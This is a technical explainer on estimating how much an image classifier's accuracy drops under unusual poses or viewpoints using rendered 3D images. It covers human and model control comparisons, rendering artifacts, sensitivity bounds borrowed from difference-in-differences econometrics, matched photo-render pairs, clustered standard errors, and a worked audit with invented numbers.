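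They then rendered each object in 180 random rotations and chose one that EfficientNet recognised and one that it didn't. EfficientNet recognised every rotation of six objects, so the final set had 51 upright images and 96 rotated ones.

Twenty-four people chose between two names for each picture. Half saw it for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by 500 milliseconds of coloured noise to interrupt their visual processing. In another round they saw the same pictures with no time limit and took two seconds on average. Each person saw each object in only one pose, so recognising it upright couldn't help them identify it in another pose later. Five image classifiers and seven vision-language models answered the same questions.

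Ollikka and colleagues compare the drops without subtracting one from another. The last two columns are calculated from their scores.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated | Drop | Drop minus people's, no time limit | Drop minus people's, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 | −0.9 | | |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 | 9.6 | | |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 | 20.4 | | |
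| Five classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 | 32.5 | 33.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 32.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 | 15.2 | 16.1 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 | −18.1 |

The choice of viewing time changes the second difference by 21 points and reverses its sign for GPT-4o. People with no time limit are the right control for testing whether the pictures contain enough information to tell the two names apart. The pictures clearly do, so missing information explains almost none of the classifiers' loss. The 40-millisecond scores are more useful for studying how human vision works. At that speed, people and classifiers were similarly accurate on rotated objects but tended to fail on different pictures.

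The classifiers' 33-point drop is probably too large, because EfficientNet had failed on nearly half of the rotated images and the other classifiers tended to fail on the same ones. They averaged 54.2 percent on those images and 80.0 percent on the rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised, while people did about equally well on both. Counting only the recognised images reduces the classifiers' drop to 19.6 points, but that selection favours the classifiers. Based on the earlier experiments, Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5 percent. Weighting the two groups of images by that rate gives the classifiers about 76 percent on rotated objects, a drop of about 23 points.

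The other reason is that the question changed with the pose. The wrong name in each pair came from EfficientNet's guesses about that image. The wrong name was "banjo" for the upright guitar, but "plectrum" and "whistle" for the two rotated ones. For the airliner, it was "warplane" in the upright pose, and "space shuttle" and "missile" in the rotated poses. A person can rule out a whistle more easily than a banjo, which may be why people did slightly better on rotated objects than on upright ones. Offering the same two names in every pose would have avoided this.

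People with no time limit also scored so close to 100 percent that accuracy could hardly reveal a moderate difficulty. Ollikka and colleagues repeated their statistical tests with z-scores, which give more weight to changes near 100 percent, and reached the same conclusions. But z-scores can't reveal a difficulty if the test was too easy to detect it. The test would be harder if people had to name the object without a list of options. Response times could also reveal difficulty, since Abbas and Deny cite an older experiment in which people took longer to name an object the further it was from upright.

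### Artifacts that don't bother people

Ollikka and colleagues argue that only rotation can cause a difference between their conditions, because the object is the same and there is no background. This is true, but rotation also brings the unfinished underside of a 3D object into view. To check that the classifiers could handle synthetic images, the researchers tested them on objects turned only 10 degrees from upright, and the scores ranged from 91.1 to 100 percent. These scores make a large rendering gap unlikely near the reference condition, but they are very weak evidence about the gap when the object is upside down.

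People with no time limit were just as accurate when the objects were turned, so subtracting their drop leaves the classifiers' drop almost unchanged. This second difference rules out missing information as the main cause of the classifiers' drop, but it doesn't correct for any artifacts. If rough undersides lower the classifiers' accuracy by 15 points and don't affect people's, all 15 points remain in the 33-point difference.

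People and networks probably react differently to graphics. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues made 120,000 images of 3D objects from many viewpoints, with substituted surface textures and either with or without shading and the shadows an object casts on itself. Renderers often simplify these features, which, as the paper's title says, affect people and networks differently.

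Some of the mistakes in the unusual-pose test suggest the same thing. All five classifiers called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people who saw it for 40 milliseconds got it right. Most people failed to recognize a jellyfish, probably because its outline resembles a lampshade, but the classifiers identified it correctly. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, though they add that testing this properly would require changing the objects' textures independently of their structure. If they are right, an artifact that damages fine detail would harm networks more than people, and subtracting the human drop would not remove the artifact's effect.

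Gemini's score shows that the artifacts don't stop every network from recognising the rotated objects. The artifacts may still have caused the classifiers to fail, since Gemini was trained differently. Ollikka and colleagues also note that the 3D objects were available online, so Gemini may have seen them in training. All these vision-language models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

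### People and newer models

More recent comparisons with people mostly test spatial reasoning instead of recognition. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed people and 12 vision-language models pairs of product images taken on a turntable and asked how far the object had turned. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, was right 97.9 percent of the time about whether the object had turned, but only 53.1 percent of the time about whether the turn was small, medium or large. People scored 88.9 percent on the second question, and guessing would score 33.3 percent. People's scores show that the images contained enough information to do much better than the model did.

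Wang and colleagues also used a control that needs no human observers or additional models. When they asked three open models to pick the exact angle from a list, the models chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8 percent of the time. With the images removed, that rose to at least 97.5 percent. This preference can't be a rendering artifact, because it persists without images. An auditor could run the same check on a rendered test by leaving out the renders.

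People don't always do better than models. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people scored 93.3 percent on a task about the distribution of colours, while the best frontier model scored 6.0. On another of the 13 tasks, the best open-weight model beat people by 26.7 points. A penalty that lowered the models' scores equally on every task couldn't produce both results. Human performance therefore can't be assumed to be the best possible, and the auditor has to check whether it is for each task.

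Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, found that VGGT, a network trained on many views of the same scenes, matches people at one such task. Each viewer saw three images, two of one object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and had to pick out the different object. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, people averaged 78.9 and VGGT averaged 83.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. The vision network DINOv2 scored only 28.5 when the researchers compared its features directly.

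VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so the features that DINOv2 extracts must still contain enough information to match the objects. Damage to the images therefore can't be the main reason for DINOv2's low score. Human accuracy also rose with VGGT's confidence, from 63.0 percent on the images where it was least confident to 92.5 percent where it was most confident. An auditor who can't test people on every image could perhaps use such a network to identify the images that people would find hard, at least for matching shapes.

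### Networks trained on renders

If a network is trained and tested on images from the same renderer, a shift from photographs to renders cannot explain its errors. Ruiz and colleagues came close to this in the supplement to their comparison of ConvNeXt and Swin. They *fine-tuned* all the already trained networks, or trained them further, with 30 passes through renders of the test objects in their usual pose under bright light. They then rotated the objects through a full circle and measured the retention rates again.

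After fine-tuning, the networks still lost many correct answers as the objects turned, and ConvNeXt still generally kept more than Swin. Unfamiliarity with renders in general is therefore unlikely to explain the original results. But some of the small ConvNeXts now failed badly when the object faced directly away from the camera, which they hadn't done before fine-tuning. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that these networks had overfitted to features visible in the usual pose. The fine-tuning control may therefore have caused part of the weakness.

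The fine-tuned networks had also seen only artifacts visible from the front. If the back of the 3D microwave is crudely modelled, it was as unfamiliar after fine-tuning as before. Including every pose in the training images would fix this but would also teach the networks to recognise microwaves from behind, which is the ability under test.

Backgrounds raise the same problem. A model fine-tuned on rendered cows that always stand on grass may learn the grass shortcut from the renders, while one fine-tuned on cows against random backgrounds may unlearn a shortcut it learned from photographs. One compromise is to fine-tune the model on rendered furniture in plain rooms. It would then become familiar with the renderer's lighting and surfaces without learning anything about cows or grass, though badly rendered fur would still be unfamiliar.

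Training only on renders gives a cleaner experiment, but the resulting model resembles the audited one even less. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered 11 object categories, with 40 3D models per category and 1,000 images per model. They gave all the objects the same plain material and kept the background constant. They drew camera positions, camera tilts and lights at random from the same fixed ranges for training and testing.

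Even so, the networks made many mistakes. Madan and colleagues then started from images that a network had classified correctly and searched for a small change in camera or lighting that would make it fail. The table gives results, in percent, for four of their seven networks.

| Network | Accuracy, 3D models seen in training | Accuracy, new 3D models | Camera search found an error | Light search found an error |
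|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75 | 70 | 71 | 42 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 74 | 45 | 40 |
| ViT | 58 | 59 | 85 | 65 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 65 | 86 | 55 |

For ResNet18, the camera changes that caused errors averaged 1.83 percent of the available range, and the lighting changes averaged 6.52 percent. The anti-aliased network, designed to tolerate small image shifts, did better but still failed often. These failures can occur without a mismatch between photographs and renders, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a model's instability on renders comes from the graphics.

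The search results measure how often a search finds an error before it runs out of attempts, so they shouldn't be subtracted from a drop in accuracy. If each nearby image had an independent 5 percent chance of causing an error, 50 attempts would find at least one error 92 percent of the time, even though average accuracy near the starting image was 95 percent. To use this test as a control, the auditor would have to run the same search, with the same number of attempts, on both models.

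Where the errors occurred is more relevant to a within-render contrast. Madan and colleagues found no clear concentration of errors at particular camera positions or tilts, including views that people find difficult. But Abbas and Deny's photograph-trained networks did worst with objects turned by about 90 degrees. This suggests that networks struggle with unusual poses largely because those poses are rare in photographs, and that a network can learn to handle them. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different objects and renderers, and Madan and colleagues plotted where the errors fell without reporting accuracy for each viewpoint. Training on every viewpoint equally also removes the imbalance that an auditor would want to detect in a photograph-trained model.

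### Another network trained on photographs

A second network trained on photographs is the easiest control to run, since it only has to classify images the auditor has already rendered. It is also more likely than a person to respond to rendering artifacts as the audited model does, including patterns in fine detail that people can't see.

Comparing two networks cancels any weakness they share, along with the rendering artifacts. In the unusual-pose test, the classifier SWAG lost 30 points when the objects were turned, and the other four classifiers lost 33 on average. SWAG therefore appears slightly more robust than the other classifiers, but it is far less robust than people who had no time limit. Similarly, if every available network learned to expect cows on grass, comparing the networks with each other would not reveal it.

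An auditor can check how much two networks have in common by comparing which images they get wrong. If each network gets 70 percent right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 49 percent of images and both wrong on 9 percent, so they will agree on 58 percent by chance. Ollikka and colleagues measured *error consistency*, which is 0 when agreement is at the chance level and 1 when it is perfect. The classifiers were significantly more consistent with each other than with people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. This makes them good controls for artifacts that disturb all of them, but bad controls for shared shortcuts. Error consistency can't separate the two, because either would make the networks fail on the same images.

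Networks with very different drops are more informative. On Abbas and Deny's renders, the most fragile network lost 31 points more than the best EfficientNet. Both saw the same images, so most of the fragile network's loss must have been avoidable. The EfficientNet had trained on far more photographs, with augmentations that included rotation. That training may have helped with the poses, the artifacts or both.

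The best control for a suspected shortcut would be a near copy of the audited model. The auditor could train the same network twice, once on ordinary photographs and once on photographs in which cows appear equally often on every background. The two copies would probably respond to rendering artifacts in much the same way, so if the first copy's performance dropped more when a rendered cow was moved from grass to sand, that would be good evidence of the shortcut. This requires access to the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model, which outside auditors seldom have.

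## Bounding the error when the gap may change

A control viewer removes part of the growth in the rendering gap, but the auditor rarely knows how much is left. Another approach is to set a limit on how much the gap may have changed and report every real drop consistent with that limit.

### A range in place of a single number

The drop on real images equals the within-render contrast minus the growth of the gap. If the contrast is 30 points and the gap grew or shrank by at most 10, the real drop is between 20 and 40. Justifying that limit is hard. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) proposes a way for economists to do it. Economists studying a policy can often see how far two groups drifted apart before it began. They then assume that the later drift was at most M times the largest earlier drift, rather than zero, and report results for several values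 of M.

An auditor can use photographs of easier views in place of data from the years before the policy. In an invented example, an auditor has photographed objects from the front, the back and both sides, but not from above. The rendering gaps in these four views are 15, 18, 12 and 16 points, so the largest difference between any two is 6 points. On renders, accuracy falls by 30 points from the front view to the top view. If the gap changes by at most 6M points between the front and the top, the real drop is between 30 − 6M and 30 + 6M points.

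| M | Largest change allowed | Real drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 6 | 24 to 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 to 42 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 to 60 |

The row where M is 0 assumes a constant gap. The conclusion that the top view causes any drop in accuracy holds until M reaches 5, which economists call the *breakdown value*. The ranges are in percentage points and would differ on another scale. They also don't show which values are more likely, so at M = 2 a real drop of 18 points is as compatible with the assumption as one of 30.

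Whether a given M is generous depends on the case. Rambachan and Roth reanalysed a study of France's 2009 cut in the sales tax on restaurant meals, which compared restaurants with other service firms. Profits in the two groups had not moved in parallel before the cut, so the usual assumption was already doubtful. At M = 1, the cut still raised restaurant profits in 2009 by between 7 and 36 percent. The breakdown value of about 2 isn't very reassuring, because France was in a deep recession that year, which could easily have affected restaurants more than anything in the calmer years before had.

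The breakdown value also depends on the benchmark. In the example with the four views, it is 30 divided by 6, or 5. If the auditor had chosen views whose gaps differed by only 1 point, the value would have been 30, and the conclusion would have looked almost impossible to challenge. An auditor should therefore report the benchmark in points along with M, and say which views it came from.

### When the hard view is unlike the others

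A benchmark from easy views may be a poor guide to the gap at an extreme pose. Scans often leave the underside of a mug unfinished, so the gap could stay almost constant as the mug turns on the table and then jump when someone tips it over. Scaling up the earlier changes would not predict that jump, because the artifact that causes it appeared in none of the earlier views. A better benchmark would include photographs of at least a few objects from below.

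When views come in order, as camera elevations do, the auditor can limit how much the gap changes from one view to the next. Rambachan and Roth apply their limit to each step between neighbouring periods, so the range widens with distance from the data. In the French study, the range for the average effect over four years includes zero at M = 1, although the range for the first year does not.

They also describe a different limit, for drifts that build up steadily. Suppose the gap is 10 points at an elevation of 0 degrees, 12 at 15 degrees and 14 at 30 degrees, and accuracy on renders falls by 30 points between 0 and 90 degrees. If the gap keeps growing by 2 points per 15-degree step, it will have grown by 12 points at 90 degrees, and the real drop is 18. If the auditor doubts that the growth is this steady, they could let the growth per step change by up to 1 point from each step to the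 next. The total growth is then between 2 and 22 points, and the real drop is between 8 and 28. This range excludes 30, the real drop if the gap were constant, because the auditor has already seen the gap growing.

The same thing happened when Rambachan and Roth reanalysed a study of American laws that made school districts bargain with teachers' unions. The original study estimated that the laws lowered later employment among women who had been pupils at the time. But women's employment had already been falling in the comparison, and if that trend continued in a nearly straight line, the estimated effect became positive.

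Bach, Klaassen and colleagues (2025) object in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* that researchers may find it hard to choose such limits. One alternative they offer is to leave out a known influence and use the change in the estimate to judge how much an unknown influence could distort it. For example, an auditor could remove the contact shadows from the renders. If the contrast moves by 4 points, the auditor has some basis for a limit of 4 or 8 points on the combined effect of all unknown artifacts. The limit is still a guess, since unknown artifacts may have larger effects than known ones.

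### Why passing a pre-test is not enough

An auditor who tests whether the gap changes among the photographed views, finds no significant change, and treats the gap as constant everywhere may still get a biased estimate. Economists routinely run this kind of *pre-test* on the years before a policy. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth took 12 papers from three leading economics journals and calculated how steep a steady drift would have to be for the usual test to catch it 80 percent of the time. The bias from a drift that steep was often comparable to the effect estimated in the original paper, and sometimes larger.

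Small sets of photographs have the same problem. With 100 unrelated photographs per view and accuracy near 70 percent, the standard error of a change in the gap is at least 6.5 points, even if the rendered scores contain no error. The test therefore detects a change only if the estimate exceeds about 13 points. If the gap changes by 6 points, the auditor will still see a "pass" about 85 percent of the time.

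Relying on a passed pre-test can even increase the bias. In most of the cases Roth simulated, the bias was larger among the data sets that passed than among all of them, and sometimes more than twice as large. This could happen to an auditor when the reference condition lies between the pre-test view and the hard view. If the gap grows with elevation, a test for growth between 15 and 45 degrees is most likely to miss it when the model happens to score unusually well on the 45-degree renders, which makes the gap there look small. That score also inflates the drop from 45 to 90 degrees, which the growing gap had already inflated. If the reference condition is the lowest view, the chance error that hides the growth instead offsets some of the bias. With a large and varied set of renders, chance has little effect on the scores, and the test's low power is the more serious problem.

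Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, agree with these criticisms but think economists should keep testing and ask a different question. The researcher first decides how much drift is acceptable. If the test shows that the earlier drift was below that level, the researcher assumes the later drift was no worse and widens the confidence interval to allow for it. Otherwise, the researcher reports no estimate. Mikhaeil and Harshaw applied this to a Vietnamese reform that abolished some local councils. Cultural programmes and tap water passed the test, and both intervals included zero. Agricultural centres failed, so they gave no interval for that outcome.

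This seems a good rule for rendered tests too. If the gap changes by 25 points between the front and the side of a mug, the auditor has little reason to trust any multiple of that figure as a bound for the top, and should probably fix the renders first. But the rule still extrapolates from views with photographs to a view without them. Bach and colleagues call pre-testing a plausibility check, since trends can be parallel before a policy and diverge after it, or diverge before it and be parallel after.

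### Photographs at both factor values

The auditor can avoid extrapolating by also photographing the hard view. With photographs and renders from both the front and the top, the auditor can estimate how much the gap grows instead of bounding it.

The difficulty is that this takes many photographs. With 100 unpaired photographs per view and accuracy near 70 percent, the standard error is about 4.6 points for each score and about 6.5 points for the real drop. A measured drop of 20 points would have a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 33. Reducing the standard error of the drop to 2 points takes roughly 1,050 photographs per view. These photographs can be used to estimate the real drop without the renders, so the renders are useful only if they make the estimate more precise.

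If each photograph has a matching render, the auditor can compute the contrast on a very large set of renders and subtract the growth of the gap as measured on the matched pairs. Much of the variation between scenes cancels within each pair. If the model is right on one version and wrong on the other in 15 percent of pairs, split about evenly between the two directions, then 100 pairs per view give the growth of the gap a standard error of 5.5 points. Four unrelated sets of 100 images would give 9.2 points. The photographs alone give a standard error of 6.5 points, so the matched pairs improve on them only a little.

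Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found savings of about this size with a real robot arm. They made 3D models of around 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, each from a single photograph. They then estimated the robot's average success from 60 tests run both in reality and in simulation, plus many more run only in simulation. For one policy, with up to 700 extra simulations, the correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.72, and the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 percent. For another, with over 2,100 extra simulations, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent. When they restricted the second policy to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

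If real and simulated scores have the same variance, their difference varies less than the real score alone only when their correlation is above 0.5. Below that, correcting the simulator adds more noise than it removes. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a related method that gives simulated results less weight when they predict the real ones poorly, so even a weak correlation can help. However, Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from that method could miss the true value more often than they should.

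### Matching one rock with one rock

In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) paired photographs of an artificial lunar landscape with two sets of renders, each made with a different formula for how the ground reflects light. They matched each photographed rock with its rendered counterpart, ran a detector on both images, and scored the rock in each from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the detector's box and the correct one. The Instance Performance Difference is the average absolute difference between the two scores in a pair. For a detector trained on photographs, it was 0.23 with one formula and 0.32 with the other, so the first set of renders was the better substitute for the photographs.

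Matching the photographs to the renders was awkward even in this small scene. Some rocks were hidden in shadow in the photographs but visible in the renders, and the cameras did not line up exactly, so Chen and Negrut needed an algorithm to pair the rocks.

An auditor who borrows the idea should keep the sign of each difference. If rendering raises the score by 0.2 for half the rocks and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest, the average absolute difference is 0.2, even though the rendering gap is zero. The auditor should calculate the average signed difference from the front and from the top, then subtract one from the other.

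Keeping the sign of each difference also helps when images are imperfectly matched. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, rendered the same laboratory repeatedly, shifting the camera by random errors of about 1 degree and 1 centimetre. A detector's scores for the same traffic cone still differed noticeably between versions, although the graphics were the same. Signed differences mostly average this jitter out, whereas absolute differences add it up. Elmquist and colleagues instead compared the spread of scores among groups of similar-looking cones, partly because matched images are so difficult to collect.

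### Thousands of renders of sixteen objects

All these ranges also depend on how precisely the auditor knows the 30-point drop on renders. A paired test such as McNemar's suits this data because the same scenes appear in both views. With few scenes, the version of the test matters. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) give a medical example with 21 children, of whom seven changed in one direction and one in the other. The traditional exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, and the less cautious mid-p test 0.039. They recommend the mid-p test, whose false alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5 percent in 9,595 scenarios.

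With thousands of renders, the result depends heavily on the assumption that the pairs are independent and hardly at all on which variant of McNemar's test is used. For example, suppose 16 objects are each rendered in 200 scenes from the front and in the same 200 from the top. Four of the objects lose 80 percent of their scenes in the top view, and the other twelve are unaffected. The average drop is 20 points, with 640 losses and no gains. If the 3,200 pairs are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.7 points, and under McNemar's test the drop is 25 standard errors from zero.

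But the drop comes from only four objects. The standard error based on the 16 objects' separate drops is 8.9 points, and rendering ten times as many scenes would not change it. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes a version of McNemar's test for clustered data, which adds up each cluster's net change, squares the total, and divides it by the sum of the squared changes. For the 16 objects, this puts the drop 2 standard errors from zero, which is barely significant. Even that may overstate the evidence, because if each affected object were equally likely to get easier or harder, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight.

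Resampling shows the same thing without a formula. The auditor draws 16 objects at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the renders of each, recalculates the drop, and does this thousands of times. About 1 percent of the draws contain none of the four affected objects and show no drop. Resampling individual images would never produce such a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with text, resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping reading questions by passage tripled the standard error on one test, from 0.44 to 1.34.

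Whether to group by object depends on which objects the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the data alone can't determine this choice. In a simulation with 100 groups, they obtained a standard error of 0.004 without clustering and 0.100 with it, and the smaller one was correct because the sample included every group they were interested in. Similarly, if a factory robot handles only 16 parts and the auditor has rendered all of them, more renders make the answer more precise. But if the 16 objects stand for mugs, hammers and lemons in general, the auditor has only 16 independent observations, however many renders there are of each.

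### One audit from design to range

A shop wants to know how much accuracy an image classifier will lose if the shop moves the camera from the counter to the ceiling. The figures here are invented.

The auditor draws 240 products at random from the catalogue, scans them, and renders each from the front and the top in the same 50 scenes. They photograph a random 60 of the products from the front, back and sides, and make a matching render for each photograph. Before running the classifier, they choose percentage points as the scale and the front as the reference condition. They also decide to report no range if the gap changes by more than 12 points among the photographed views.

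On the renders, accuracy falls by 30 points, with a standard error of 2 points when the auditor resamples by product. The largest change in the gap among the photographed views is 6 points, with a standard error of 3, so the audit goes ahead. The auditor adds sampling error to each end of the range, treating the two errors as independent. This calculation is rough, partly because the largest of several noisy changes tends to be too large. Rambachan and Roth provide software that handles both kinds of uncertainty more carefully.

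| Basis | Real drop | With sampling error (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 30 | 26 to 34 |
| M = 1 | 24 to 36 | 17 to 43 |
| M = 2 | 18 to 42 | 6 to 54 |
| Matched photographs from above | 22 | 15 to 29 |

Sampling error lowers the breakdown value from 5 to about 2.5, because M multiplies any error in the benchmark. The auditor can say that the ceiling camera will probably do worse, but the shop would decide differently for a drop of 6 points than for a drop of 54.

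So the auditor photographs the same 60 products from above. On the matched pairs, the gap is 8 points larger from above than from the front. This is more than any change among the easier views, so the assumption behind M = 1 was wrong. Subtracting 8 from 30 gives a real drop of 22 points. Resampling by product gives a standard error of 3.8, compared with 4.5 from the photographs alone. The auditor reports a drop of 15 to 29 points for products from this catalogue, photographed under the lighting used in the audit.
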